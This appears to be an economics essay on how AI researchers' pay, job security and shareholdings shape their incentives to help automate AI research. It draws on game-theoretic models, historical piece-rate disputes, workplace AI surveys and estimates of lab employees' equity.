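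*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a related danger, that employers respond to AI by redesigning jobs around passable work at low pay. It assumes that AI reduces the effort needed for passable work more than the effort needed for excellent work. Employers must then pay more to motivate excellent work, and some redesign the job instead. A lab could do this by turning a research job into one of monitoring AI agents. In the model, workers who can adopt AI on their own do so even when it leaves both them and their employer worse off. Employers are less likely to redesign the job when workers have good outside options.

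### One refusal among many

In Wu and Sundararajan's model, each worker trains a personal AI and can stop its progress by no longer training it. But a lab's AI models learn from many people at once. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), a preliminary draft, models an employer whose AI learns from its whole workforce. In this model, a worker's future pay is a share of what the worker adds beyond what the AI could produce in the same job.

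Invented numbers show the problem this creates. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers. Each will produce work worth 100 next year and receive half of the difference between that and what the AI could produce instead. The AI would reach 20 with no help from staff, using public papers and bought data, and each researcher who helps adds 0.4. Refusing to help costs a researcher 5, through slower work and worse performance reviews. One researcher then faces these payoffs:

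| | The 99 colleagues help | The 99 colleagues refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher helps | 20 | 39.8 |
| The researcher refuses | 15.2 | 35 |

Whatever the others do, refusing costs the researcher 5 and raises their future pay by only 0.2, so they are 4.8 better off helping. But if everyone helps, each ends up with 20, when each could have had 35 if all had refused. This is a collective-action problem, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for all of them.

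The game changes a little if researchers know much the same things, as Cullen and colleagues assume. The first person to help then teaches the AI a lot, and later helpers add little. Suppose the first helper alone raises the AI from 20 to 35. That person would get 32.5, which is less than the 35 they would get if everyone refused, so the refusal could hold. But it would be fragile, because once one person has helped, for whatever reason, the others gain almost nothing by holding out and start helping too.

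Even if a whole lab refuses to help, the refusal may be pointless if rivals carry on. If the AI would reach 55 without the lab's staff, because competitors publish their methods or sell their models, each researcher gets 17.5 when everyone at the lab refuses, less than the 20 from helping. To gain anything, staff would have to act together across several labs, which takes much more bargaining power than refusing alone.

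A lab could pay each researcher for the right to train on their work. Cullen and colleagues find that this removes the reason to withhold knowledge but may not protect pay. If two researchers' records would train the AI to do the same things, the lab needs only one set, so neither researcher can charge much. In an extreme case, with at least three identical workers whose records are perfect substitutes, selling individually leaves every worker worse off than if the AI did not exist. Workers do better in the model if they sell their records as a group, so that the employer gets everyone's or nobody's. The model leaves out disagreements within the group, which could be serious in a lab where a few people think their records are worth far more than anyone else's.

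### Automating somebody else's job

Unlike most workers, AI researchers can build systems that replace many people besides themselves. A researcher who builds a better debugging agent may reduce the value of debugging skill for a thousand colleagues, and for rivals' staff once the lab releases the model. The researcher's own loss is perhaps a thousandth of the colleagues' combined loss, but the researcher may get most of the credit and perhaps a promotion. Owning shares in the lab could further strengthen the incentive to build the agent.

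A researcher who builds an agent to automate someone else's job may bear none of the loss it causes. Suppose one researcher chooses experiments and a colleague writes fast code for the lab's chips. The researcher gains from an agent that writes fast code, because they can run more experiments. The colleague gains from an agent that suggests good experiments, because good experiments make fast code more valuable. Each has a reason to automate the other's job, and if both succeed, neither can rely on their old skill. This can happen even if neither is short-sighted or willing to automate their own work.

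*Four views of AI automation*, an essay on how to measure progress towards automated AI research, argues that the lab has the most power over the process. A lab can see which tasks are holding it up, assign people to them and train models to do them. Researchers do work on automating their own jobs, but according to the essay this takes up only a small part of their time. If that is right, an individual researcher's reluctance affects the pace of automation less than Wu and Sundararajan's model implies.

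### Learning from records of staff at work

A lab may not need anyone's active help to automate research. *Four views of AI automation* points out that labs can record what researchers do and train models to do the same. Suppose a researcher rejects an agent's experiment because the test data has leaked into the training data, and explains why in two sentences. The researcher only wanted a better experiment, but the lab now has an example of a bad plan, an expert's objection and a corrected plan.

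In *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) trace what can happen to such a correction. It starts as an entry in a log. The employer can turn it into an example of a better and a worse answer, train a model on it, and build that model into a later assistant. Each step makes it harder to tell whose knowledge the system contains or to remove it. Someone can find and delete a correction in a log, but once training has spread it across a model's weights, there is no reliable way to remove one person's contribution. A researcher who leaves still has the skill but loses the prompts, notes and assistant built around it, which the employer keeps using.

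As Ekelhart and colleagues note, refusing to contribute may therefore mean giving up the agents altogether. That would be a serious loss in a lab where agents do much of the daily work. Some people would hold back if they had little to lose by it. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professionals were less willing to let AI reuse their expertise than to let other people reuse it.

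Meta tried to record its staff openly. In April 2026 it told employees about its Model Capability Initiative, which recorded keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap the programme (Business Standard, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, 2026). Some feared the data could help build their replacements. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026). It halted the programme only after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations. By mid-September Meta had not restarted it, and said that taking part would be optional if it did.

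The protest won some concessions, but the data leak makes it impossible to know whether the petition alone would have ended the recording. Meta wanted to teach models simple skills, such as choosing from drop-down menus, and has not explained whether it trained any model on the data. The case shows that a large AI developer was willing to collect its staff's work as training material, but not that a model can learn research judgement this way.

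Records of judgement do exist, however. Anthropic has used some to test its models' research judgement, and a record of a wrong turn and its outcome could also serve as a training example. If such records are enough to train an AI, the lab decides how much it learns, and the worker's choice in Wu and Sundararajan's model hardly matters. Employers could also use detailed records to see who is working hard. The information rent exists only because effort is hidden, so recording could reduce it even if no model learns from the data.

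However, labs may come to need these records less, because AI systems can also learn by trial and error on tasks that can be scored, including tasks no employee has ever done. Researchers who guard their methods would then be protecting something the lab can get another way.

### Good reasons to help

The models above include only pay and effort, but many researchers care about other things, and some want more interesting work. In the example where training improves the pair, the researcher's rent falls by 1.54. The researcher is still better off overall if losing the tedious tasks adds enjoyment worth more than 1.54 and that enjoyment doesn't depend on effort. The employer can't offset this gain by cutting the bonus, because the bonus still has to make hard work worthwhile. Anthropic's staff differ on whether working with agents is more enjoyable.

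The hope of medical and scientific progress could matter far more. Suppose automated AI research would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, and one researcher's help would bring them forward by an hour. That help would save about 114 lives. A researcher who believes this has an excellent reason to help, even if it somewhat harms their career. Their own family might also need one of those treatments.

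The same reasoning weakens the usual excuse for helping, that somebody else would do it anyway. A researcher can't take credit for the lives saved in that hour and also dismiss an hour's delay as pointless. Delay might save lives too, if it gives people time to make AI safer. With eight billion people alive, a year's delay would save more than a million lives on average if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 8,000. Nobody knows whether a year would do that, so researchers can reasonably put the treatments first if they think extra time would make little difference to safety, or refuse to help if they think it would make a lot.

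Some researchers also believe that AI research will be automated soon whatever they do, and that it would be safer if a careful lab did it first. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5% if the careful lab gets there first and 15% if a rival does. A team that raises the careful lab's chance of winning by one percentage point reduces the overall risk by 0.1 points, which is a large effect for one team. But if its work also makes every lab hurry, and this adds 0.2 points to the risk whoever wins, the team has raised the overall risk by 0.1 points.

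*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. Staff at both could sincerely believe that their own lab should win, though at most one group can be right that its lab is the safest. The belief is also convenient for anyone who enjoys the work or owns shares in the company, and it is very hard for outsiders to tell how much these interests influence it.

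## How workers in other trades treated inventions that replaced them

Factory workers faced a similar choice long before AI. A spinner or machinist who found a faster way to work could show the employer or keep quiet, and many kept quiet. Employers often paid them a piece rate, a fixed sum for each item, which gave them a reason to welcome inventions that raised output. But employers tended to cut the rate once workers started earning much more. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for workers holding back output or ideas because employers respond to improvements by tightening the terms.

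Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour by making 10 parts at $2 each, then invents a clamp that raises output to 15 parts. At the old rate, the worker would earn $30 an hour. If the employer cuts the rate to $1.33, the worker has to make 15 parts to earn the same $20. A worker who expects this is better off using the clamp in secret, still making 10 parts an hour and having an easier day.

Managers knew that workers deliberately slowed their work. In a 1911 book on scientific management, Frederick Winslow Taylor called this "soldiering" and wanted to stop it. Yet Trattner (2026) reports in *The question behind AI panic* that Taylor also recalled telling the workers in his machine shop that he would resist producing more if he were in their position.

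### Why employers cut the rate

Cutting workers' pay when they come up with good ideas looks self-defeating, and some people said so at the time. In 1898 D. F. Schloss, an early expert on pay, advised employers to "rigorously abstain from nibbling their wages down". *Worker Cooperation and the Ratchet Effect* (Carmichael and Macleod, 2000) shows why employers in a competitive market cut pay anyway. *When Piece Rates Work* (Huberman, 1995) draws on an earlier version of this argument, which depends on how quickly ideas spread.

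Suppose each part in the example also needs $3 of metal, so it costs $5 to make. An employer who keeps paying workers $2 a part after the invention still spends $5 on each. But the clamp doesn't stay secret for long, perhaps because an employee leaves to start a new firm. The new firm teaches its workers to use the clamp and pays them $1.33 a part, so they still earn $20 an hour. Its parts cost $4.33. The first employer now has to cut the rate or lose customers, so workers have little reason to rely on a promise to hold the rate, even if the employer means it.

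Huberman describes the problem as a game. A firm does best if its workers give full effort and it then cuts their pay rate, but it would rather keep the rate steady than have workers hold back. Workers like a steady rate best and full effort for a lower rate least. They expect a cut, so they hold back, although both sides would be better off with full effort at a steady rate.

Repeating the game can solve this, because a firm that cuts the rate once loses its workers' trust. Suppose the firm makes a profit of 5 each year it keeps the rate, 8 in the year it cuts it, and 2 each year after that, because workers hold back. Keeping the rate then earns at least as much as cutting it if the relationship has at least an even chance of lasting another year, each year. At exactly even odds, either choice yields an expected total profit of 10.

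The promise fails if both sides know which year will be the last. The firm has no reason to keep the rate in that year, so the workers hold back. The firm then loses nothing by cutting the rate a year earlier, and the same reasoning applies to every year before it.

### The cotton spinners' price lists

Carmichael and Macleod also argue that firms sheltered from competition can use piece rates to get workers' cooperation. Their first example is cotton spinning in nineteenth-century England. Huberman (1991) found in the records of M'Connel and Kennedy, a leading Manchester firm, that spinners would not raise their output unless they shared in the gains. The firm had to accept stable piece rates, which a Manchester price list set down in 1829.

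By the end of the century, two such lists, from the towns of Bolton and Oldham, determined the earnings of 75% of the spinners in Lancashire. The lists gave a price for each grade of yarn, size of machine and speed of production. Employers raised or lowered pay by 5% to 10% with the state of trade, but did not change the lists even as output per worker rose.

In Fall River, Massachusetts, by contrast, employers kept cutting spinners' rates throughout the century. A difference in attitudes is unlikely to explain this, because many of the first spinners there had come from Lancashire, where they had already fought for steady rates. Huberman points instead to mobility. Lancashire workers were moving around less by the time many of the lists came in. Each district also specialised in one kind of yarn, so firms and workers could watch each other and punish anyone who broke the agreement. Fall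 River spinners moved between mills, regions and occupations. They did earn more than Lancashire spinners, however, because a strong, hard-working man had plenty of other options.

The lists made it difficult for Lancashire to switch to alternatives such as ring-spinning, because they fitted one kind of machine and one way of organising the work. An agreement that persuades workers to accept small improvements can make a large one harder to adopt.

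### Lincoln Electric

The second exception is Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment in Cleveland, Ohio. Its production workers accept longer or shorter weeks as demand changes, and earn piece rates plus a yearly bonus. In return, the company promises not to lay them off for lack of business, as Fortune (2023) describes. Lincoln formalized the policy in 1958 by guaranteeing workers with more than two years' service at least 30 hours a week for 49 weeks a year, according to Sharplin (1985), in *Human Resource Planning*. *The Enduring Management Wisdom of Lincoln*, a later account in strategy+business, gives the threshold as three years. PBS (2013) reported that the company had had no layoffs since at least 1948.

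Lincoln also pays for ideas through a suggestion scheme, which Jackson, Schuler and Werner (2018), in *The Lincoln Electric Company*, trace to 1929. A useful suggestion now earns points towards the bonus, which was about 25% of wages in 1934 and has recently about equalled a year's wages. Employees have also been able to buy shares since 1925. The company claims to have been more than twice as productive as other manufacturers from 1945 onwards, and outside information tends to support this.

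So workers may share labour-saving ideas if they expect to keep their jobs and get part of the gain. Lincoln combined so many policies that it is hard to say which matters most. Its guarantee also covers only 30 hours a week for 49 weeks, or 1,470 hours a year, which is 71% of the hours in a full year of 40-hour weeks. The company could therefore cut a worker's hours by more than a quarter without breaking the guarantee.

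Growing sales probably made the promise easier to keep, since a company that sells six times as much can double each worker's output and still need more workers. Lincoln cut the price of its most popular welding electrode from 16 cents a pound in 1929 to 4.7 cents in 1938, and its total sales rose about sixfold between 1934 and 1941.

### Hiring fewer people in order to keep them

A company can also avoid cutting jobs later by hiring fewer people at first. *Innovating Yourself Out of a Job* (Rauh, 2025) models a firm over two periods. In the first, workers both produce goods and look for improvements. In the second, the firm needs fewer workers because of those improvements. Rauh finds that under the best contract for the firm, it hires fewer people at the start than it otherwise would.

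A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a factory could use 100 workers this year but will need only 80 next year if they suggest improvements. Each worker then has a one-in-five chance of losing a job that is worth $20,000 more than the next best one. Helping costs each worker $4,000 on average, so the factory has to add $4,000 per worker, or $400,000 in total, to the reward for good ideas. If it hires only 80 people, nobody will lose a job and it saves the $400,000. Hiring 80 is therefore the better choice if the other 20 would have earned the factory less than $20,000 each this year.

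The factory needs this extra reward, like the information rent, only because it can't observe effort directly. Rauh finds that if effort is very hard to observe, the firm keeps its low starting number even when demand changes. Rauh observes similar distortions at Lincoln Electric, which asks for overtime in exchange for its guarantee.

An AI lab that wants its researchers to automate part of their work could do the same by hiring only as many as it expects to need afterwards. But if it expects to need nobody, hiring fewer researchers can't make their jobs safe, so it has to pay them for the loss or find another way to get their help.

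### People whose job is to invent

Corporate inventors are more like AI researchers than spinners and welders are, because they are hired to invent, whereas spinners and welders invented on the side. In *The Paradox of Inventors' Job Security*, Wehrheim, Melero and Palomeras studied how job security affects what corporate inventors invent. US states adopted wrongful-discharge laws, which make it harder to fire someone without a valid reason, at different times between 1980 and 1999. This let the researchers compare the change in inventors' patents after a state adopted a law with the change over the same years in states that had not. According to Wehrheim's *What kind of innovation do you want to create?* (2026), the study followed 82,000 inventors at publicly traded companies.

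Wehrheim found that professional inventors who gained job protection relied more on technology their company already had, and their patents were less novel but worth more to the company. Wehrheim accepts the common view that secure employees take more risks, since a failed project won't cost them their job, but only for employees in general, whose innovation is optional.

Wehrheim's explanation is that job security changes which skills are worth learning. An engineer who expects to stay for fifteen years has reason to master equipment that only one company uses, while one who might lose the job next year does better to work on things that any employer would value.

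If AI researchers respond the same way, those who feel insecure will prefer projects that would impress another lab. Building an agent around one lab's private code and tools is a poor way to do that. Fear of replacement could therefore slow the automation of research at a lab even if nobody there meant to resist it. But the patent study doesn't test this. It compares people who were easier to fire with people who were harder to fire, and few of their patents from the 1980s and 1990s could have described machines that invent.

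### Who gains and who loses when companies innovate

A worker who hides a good idea may still lose their job to a competitor's idea. Green, Kogan and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *Winners and Losers*, using US earnings records for 780,000 people at 9,700 firms from 1980 to 2020. They valued each patent by how the owner's share price moved when the patent was granted, then tracked workers' earnings for years afterwards, even if they changed employers.

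The table gives their estimates for the five years after innovation increases by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much firms differ. The earnings rows show the change in earnings growth over that period.

| | Own employer innovates more | Competitors innovate more |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's profits | +5.6% | −4.1% |
| Number of people the firm employs | +2.9% | −2.7% |
| Average worker's earnings | +0.8 points | −1.2 points |
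| Earnings of the top 5% of earners | +2.6 points | −4 points |
| Chance of losing the job involuntarily | −0.33 points | +0.81 points |

Workers lose more from a competitor's success than they gain from their employer's, even though the employer's profits change by a similar amount in each case. Green and colleagues' explanation is that a growing firm shares its gains with new hires, while existing staff bear the whole loss when a firm shrinks. The losses also last longer. After ten years, innovation by competitors still costs the average worker 1.2 points, while the benefit from the employer's own innovation has faded to 0.6 points.

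If an employer and its competitors all innovate more by the same amount, the estimates add up to a loss of 0.4 points for the average worker and 1.4 points for the top 5% of earners. When competitors innovate, a typical top earner loses about 2 points, but the 5th percentile of top earners' results falls by 7.1 points. Many highly paid workers are barely affected, while a few lose their jobs and never find one as good.

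Patents unlike anything the firm had filed in the previous five years raised its profits by 9.3 points, against 3.9 for more familiar ones. But they raised top earners' pay by slightly less, 2.3 points against 2.8. This is probably because some of a worker's skills are specific to an existing product, so the worker benefits when the firm improves that product and much less when it moves into a new one. An AI system that does research would be a very unfamiliar product, so this evidence suggests that the wages of a lab's existing staff would not rise in line with its profits.

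These estimates cover all kinds of patents, most of which had nothing to do with replacing staff. They also leave out employees' gains when their existing shares rise in price, which matter a great deal for AI researchers.

### What office workers hide from AI

There are many stories about programmers who secretly automate their own jobs, but few figures. The closest figures cover office workers in general. Glean, a company that sells workplace AI, surveyed 6,000 people who mostly work on computers. Of those who said AI helped them do more and better work, 36% said they hid how much it helped, Trattner reports. Some may fear looking replaceable, as Taylor's machinists did, while others may want the credit for being unusually good at their job.

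Song and colleagues studied whether people will share what they know. In June and July 2026, they recruited 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources. Each dealt with a realistic problem, such as a customer who wanted a larger discount than the salesperson could approve, and explained their reasoning. A language model turned the answers into reusable guidance, and the participant then decided whether to release it to a company. Thirty of 31 people agreed when other professionals were going to use the guidance, compared with 23 of 30 when AI systems were going to use it.

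Five people in the AI group mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one in the other group. People in the AI group also said that getting credit and being able to correct or withdraw the material later would make them more willing to share. Both mattered less to people sharing with other professionals. Still, three-quarters of people agreed to share with AI. The sample is small and the company was hypothetical, although the choices were similar when Song and colleagues offered to put the material in a real repository.

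Cullen and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 1,039 US workers. Everyone watched a video about what AI could do at work, but only half learned that employers could train it on data from monitoring their staff. Many workers had useful information in their private messages or past requests to AI models. Those who had learned about the training were about 6% less willing to share this information and 10% more likely to accept a pay cut in return for a ban on monitoring individuals' work.

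These effects are small and based on what people said they would do. They also reflect people's reactions to hearing the news, which AI researchers already know. A researcher who knows how labs train models may have been holding back for years, or may have decided long ago that holding back isn't worth the trouble.

Workers can't withhold information their employer already has. Ekelhart and colleagues cite the case of an employer that gave more than 5,000 customer-support workers an AI assistant trained on the most successful workers' conversations. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and the least experienced workers gained the most.

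An experiment at a large consulting firm, running from July 2026 to July 2027, should provide better evidence. Employees can train AI agents on their own knowledge, and half of them receive recognition, visibility and chances of promotion for the agents they create, according to Cullen in *Creating AI Coworkers*. The firm will also vary whether it merges similar agents, which should show whether people contribute less when a colleague's knowledge could replace theirs.

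### How far AI researchers resemble these workers

AI researchers change employers easily and take their ideas with them, which makes them more like the spinners of Fall River than those of Lancashire. If a lab promised to keep paying well for work that AI had made easy, it would soon face a rival that had learned the same methods and made no such promise. Carmichael and Macleod's argument about competition therefore applies well to AI labs. Researchers could still be well paid in the meantime. Fall River spinners had both high pay and unreliable piece rates because they were free to leave.

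That freedom also limits how much the earnings study applies to AI researchers. Green and colleagues think displaced workers lose so much because their skills fit one product and are worth less elsewhere. A researcher whose lab falls behind can take most of their skills to the lab that overtook it, so for now the loss should be smaller than for other top earners. The loss would be much larger if the winning lab pulled ahead by automating research, because that lab would not be hiring.

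Huberman also argues that a firm has no good reason to cut the rate when output rises because workers have become more skilled, but that a cut is "almost unavoidable" when it rises because the firm bought better machines. This distinction counts against researchers. A researcher who runs twenty experiments a week with agents has probably become better at running experiments, but most of the increase comes from models and chips that the lab paid for.

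AI researchers would find it harder than spinners did to hide their inventions. A spinner with a secret method could still spin the usual amount of yarn and collect the usual pay. A researcher who kept every good idea secret would have nothing to show at the end of the year, and an agent's logs would record many of the ideas anyway. Researchers have more control over which problems they work on and how much of their reasoning they explain. The patent study found that job security changed the direction of inventors' work, so researchers' response to automation may show up in these choices.

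The clearest difference between AI researchers and most of these workers is that the researchers own shares in their employer, though Lincoln's employees could own some too. A shareholder gets back part of whatever the employer saves on pay, but that part may be tiny. If a researcher owns 0.01% of a lab and has an idea that would cost them $200,000 in future pay, the idea has to add $2 billion to the lab's value for their shares to make up the loss. That would be implausible at a small company, but at a lab worth $500 billion it is a rise of 0.4%, which a really good idea about automating research might achieve. Shares can therefore give inventors a stake in their improvements, as the Lancashire lists did, but only if the inventors hold enough of them.

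Speed may be the most important difference. The Lancashire lists lasted for decades, and Lincoln had kept people on through many recessions before anyone studied its promise. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so neither has had time to build such a reputation. Lincoln also had a selfish reason to keep its word during a slump, because it would need the same welders when orders picked up. A lab that expects AI to do all of its research within a few years does not have that reason. In the game described earlier, the firm breaks its promise once the chance of needing the workers next year falls below one half, and researchers who expect this have a reason to hold back beforehand.

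A lab could get around this by paying in a way that doesn't depend on its goodwill. It can't write a contract that sets a fair price for every task AI might take over, just as a cotton mill couldn't foresee every new machine. But it can promise in writing to pay a fixed sum to anyone it dismisses, and a court can enforce that promise even if the lab no longer needs any researchers.

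## Pay, shares and a shorter earning horizon

A written promise of money is worth more to a researcher whose job may soon disappear. How much more depends on the job's value, including all its future pay.

### What a career is worth

Let w be a researcher's yearly pay. Future pay counts for less than pay today, partly because money in hand can earn interest, and the discount rate, r, is the percentage by which a payment loses value for each year of waiting. Suppose there is also a chance h each year that AI takes over the work and the researcher's skill loses its market. Each year of waiting then shrinks expected pay by roughly r + h, and adding up all the future years gives

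value of future pay ≈ w / (r + h).

With pay of $1 million a year and r at 5%, the results are:

| Yearly chance that the skill loses its market (h) | Even odds that this happens within | Value of future pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | $20 million |
| 3% | about 23 years | $12.5 million |
| 10% | about 7 years | $6.7 million |
| 30% | about 2 years | $2.9 million |

The 3% row roughly matches AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which respondents gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task by 2047. If a researcher once expected their skills to stay in demand until about then, and now sees even odds of that demand ending within two years, their career has lost more than three-quarters of its value, even though their salary hasn't changed.

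The formula assumes that pay stays constant, the researcher never retires and no other job follows. Retirement matters little once h is high. Retiring after 30 years cuts the $20 million to about $15.5 million but takes less than $100,000 off the $6.7 million. A later job matters more. If a displaced researcher could earn $200,000 a year in another job, the career would be worth $9.3 million at h = 10% and $6.3 million at h = 30%. The higher risk would then cost the researcher $3 million instead of $3.8 million.

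A lab could make up for the $3.8 million loss by promising a payment when the job ends. At h = 30%, the payment would have to be about $4.4 million, or nearly four and a half years' pay. It has to exceed the loss because the researcher must wait for it.

### Which rewards are worth working for

A short horizon favours rewards that arrive quickly. A researcher might have to choose between a bonus of $100,000 this year and a promotion that adds $20,000 to every future year's pay. The promotion is worth more than the bonus if h is zero ($400,000) or 10% ($133,000), but less if h is 30% ($57,000).

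The same goes for skills that take a long time to learn. Suppose a researcher could spend three years learning to write unusually fast code for AI chips, giving up $100,000 a year during that time and earning $100,000 a year more afterwards. At h = 10%, the skill is worth about $430,000 and costs about $240,000. At h = 30%, it is worth about $100,000 and costs about $190,000, so it is no longer worth learning. This assumes that AI would make the new skill obsolete at the same time as the old one. A skill that takes years to learn could still be well worth learning if AI is unlikely to replace it.

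Preparing for a job interview pays off much faster. Some applicants to Anthropic reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching, according to Fortune (2026). Aline Lerner, who founded a company that sells interview preparation, estimates that the coaching raises salary by $200,000. If this seller's estimate is right, $4,000 of coaching would pay for itself within a year if it raised the chance of an offer by two percentage points. An applicant who expected to be obsolete in two years would still have good reason to buy it.

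### Tyler Cowen's advice to work harder

The economist Tyler Cowen applies this kind of reasoning to workers in general, in an argument quoted in lennxa's *Why you should work much harder RIGHT NOW*. Cowen argues that if AI will lower the value of someone's skills, their present wage is high compared with their future one, so they should work more now, provided that effort raises their pay. If AI might raise the value of their skills, they should already be learning to use it, and they could put the extra earnings into capital and land. Cowen concludes that they should work harder in either case. TBPN Digest's summary of the argument, *Tyler Cowen says lock in now* (March 2026), notes that this avoids having to predict what AI will do to jobs.

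However, the two cases call for different kinds of work. Someone who expects their skills to lose value should work paid overtime, while someone who expects them to gain value should study, even if that may mean earning less now. Both take time, so a worker still has to guess which case is more likely.

Partial automation could also raise researchers' pay for years before full automation ends it. If pay grows at a yearly rate g while the skill has a market, the formula becomes w / (r + h − g), provided g is smaller than r + h. With h at 30% and pay growing by 20% a year, the career is worth $6.7 million, the same as with constant pay and h at 10%. Expected pay next year is still lower than this year's, because a 30% chance of earning nothing outweighs a 20% rise. Cowen's case for working now is therefore weaker but still holds, though faster growth in pay would reverse it.

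lennxa accepts Cowen's argument if AI improves gradually, but not if it improves very suddenly. In that case, lennxa argues, people should either work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, or enjoy life while they can. This objection has more force for AI researchers than for most people, since many of them could actually move to alignment work.

Once AI does most jobs, money could buy more than it does now. An employer with a huge budget can still fail to hire the right scientist today, but an owner of enough chips could then run thousands of copies of a good AI researcher. People without savings would have little chance of building wealth by working. Money could also matter much less if goods became so cheap, or public support so generous, that everyone lived well, and it would be useless to anyone AI had killed. A researcher who sees a 50% chance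 that money will be useless by then should save for that time only if, in the other case, it would do at least twice as much good as it does now.

Wealth also weakens the case for extra work. Another $100,000 can change the life of someone with student debt but makes little difference to someone with $40 million. Cowen's advice therefore suits a researcher who has just joined a lab better than one who has been there for five years.

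### Ninety-hour weeks

Some lab staff already work extremely long hours. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026), an August article based on BBC interviews, reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees described weeks-long development pushes with workweeks of more than 90 hours. A former OpenAI technical employee had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks before leaving in 2025.

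None of these accounts shows that people are working longer because they expect AI to replace them. Staff described product deadlines, crisis meetings and harsh performance reviews that could lead to sudden layoffs. TechSpot adds that companies were trying to improve models, build computing infrastructure and release products all at once. Some of the pressure may come from automation that has already happened, since employees said managers expected more output from people with AI tools.

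The former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at another AI start-up, except during intense release periods. Their skills are presumably as exposed to automation as before, which suggests that their hours changed because of the employer, though this is only one person. A proper test would compare the hours of people who do similar jobs at the same lab but disagree about how soon AI will do those jobs.

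Workers at Meta said the company moved people onto AI teams with little warning, and a former employee said that anyone who refused had to quit. The former employee also said some of these teams were "trying to replicate humans doing jobs". Workers in that position can do little to plan around the value of their skills. TechSpot reports that Meta has since softened its approach.

### When shares make up for lost pay

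Researchers at frontier labs often own shares in their employer, and automation could raise the value of those shares while lowering the value of the researchers' skills. In the example, a rise in h from 10% to 30% costs a researcher $3.8 million in future pay. A researcher with $10 million in shares breaks even if the shares rise by 38%, while one with $1 million in shares needs a rise of 381%.

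The table compares people with the same job and salary but different holdings. In each case h rises from 10% to 30%. The last two columns show the change in a researcher's total wealth, including future pay, if their own lab automates research and its shares rise by half, and if a rival does so and their lab's shares fall by half.

| Shares held | Rise needed to break even | Own lab automates research | A rival automates research |
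|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 381% | −$3.3 million | −$4.3 million |
| $10 million | 38% | +$1.2 million | −$8.8 million |
| $44 million | 9% | +$18.2 million | −$25.8 million |

If money were all that mattered, the researcher with $1 million would want every lab to hold off automating research, while the colleague with $44 million would want their own lab to do it first. They could disagree about whether to slow down even if they agreed on every fact about AI. Long-serving staff tend to have the largest holdings, because they received their shares when the price was low. Shares also tie researchers closely to their employer's success. Whether their own lab or a rival automates research first makes a difference of $44 million to the researcher with the larger holding and $1 million to the one with the smaller.

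These numbers apply to what researchers would want their lab to do, not to how hard each would work towards it, because one person's effort rarely moves the share price by anything like 50%. Large shareholdings can affect other choices, including whether to report wrongdoing.

Shares that have not vested offer much less protection. Consider a grant of $4 million in shares, of which $1 million vests at the end of each of the next four years if the researcher still works there. Even if the share price never moves, the researcher can expect to receive $3.1 million of it at h = 10% and only $1.8 million at h = 30%. A lab that automates research may also dismiss its researchers just as its share price soars, so they would lose their unvested shares when those shares are worth more. New staff would suffer most, because their shares have had the least time to vest. A lab could prevent this by promising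 that all of a researcher's shares will vest if it dismisses the researcher.

### Anthropic's staff after the listing

Anthropic's stock-market listing shows how much money employees can have at stake. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began the next day. Employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.91, along with more than 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). These holdings were worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of 5,300 employees (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). If the estimate includes unvested awards or those of former staff, current employees own less outright than these figures suggest.

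Employees' holdings vary widely around the average. Cameron reports estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 held more than $100 million, while Fore gives at least 400 for the group above $100 million. About 5,100 had more than $1 million, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), so about 2,300 held between $1 million and $10 million. If all of them were researchers like the one in the example, their shares would have to rise by between 38% and 381% to make up for the lost pay. The estimates come from models and cover all staff, including sales and law.

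Employees did not have to join Anthropic very early to become rich. The company had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, IANS reports, so at least four-fifths of its staff in September 2026 had joined within the previous 21 months. If Hill.com's upper figure is right, at least 1,800 of those recent arrivals held more than $10 million. An award of $1 million in shares at $2.91 each would have grown to $28.5 million at the listing price of $83. For someone who joins after the listing and receives the same award at $83, the shares will gain value only if the company grows beyond $1.5 trillion.

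The value of the shares may depend on automating research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. On that reading, a researcher who keeps the shares is partly betting on their own replacement. That could be a sensible hedge, like a taxi driver buying shares in a driverless-car company.

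It is hard to tell how well the hedge has worked so far. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, when it warned that AI might soon build itself (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). The listing price implied a valuation about 55% higher in under six months, though existing shares gained less because part of the increase was new money from investors. By Mowshowitz's account, revenue also grew 45% in the third quarter, so the share price could have risen sharply even if nobody had changed their mind about automated research.

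Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, also describes Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock carries votes on certain limited matters but has no economic rights, so it doesn't add to their wealth. A company that the co-founders control holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

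### Selling the shares

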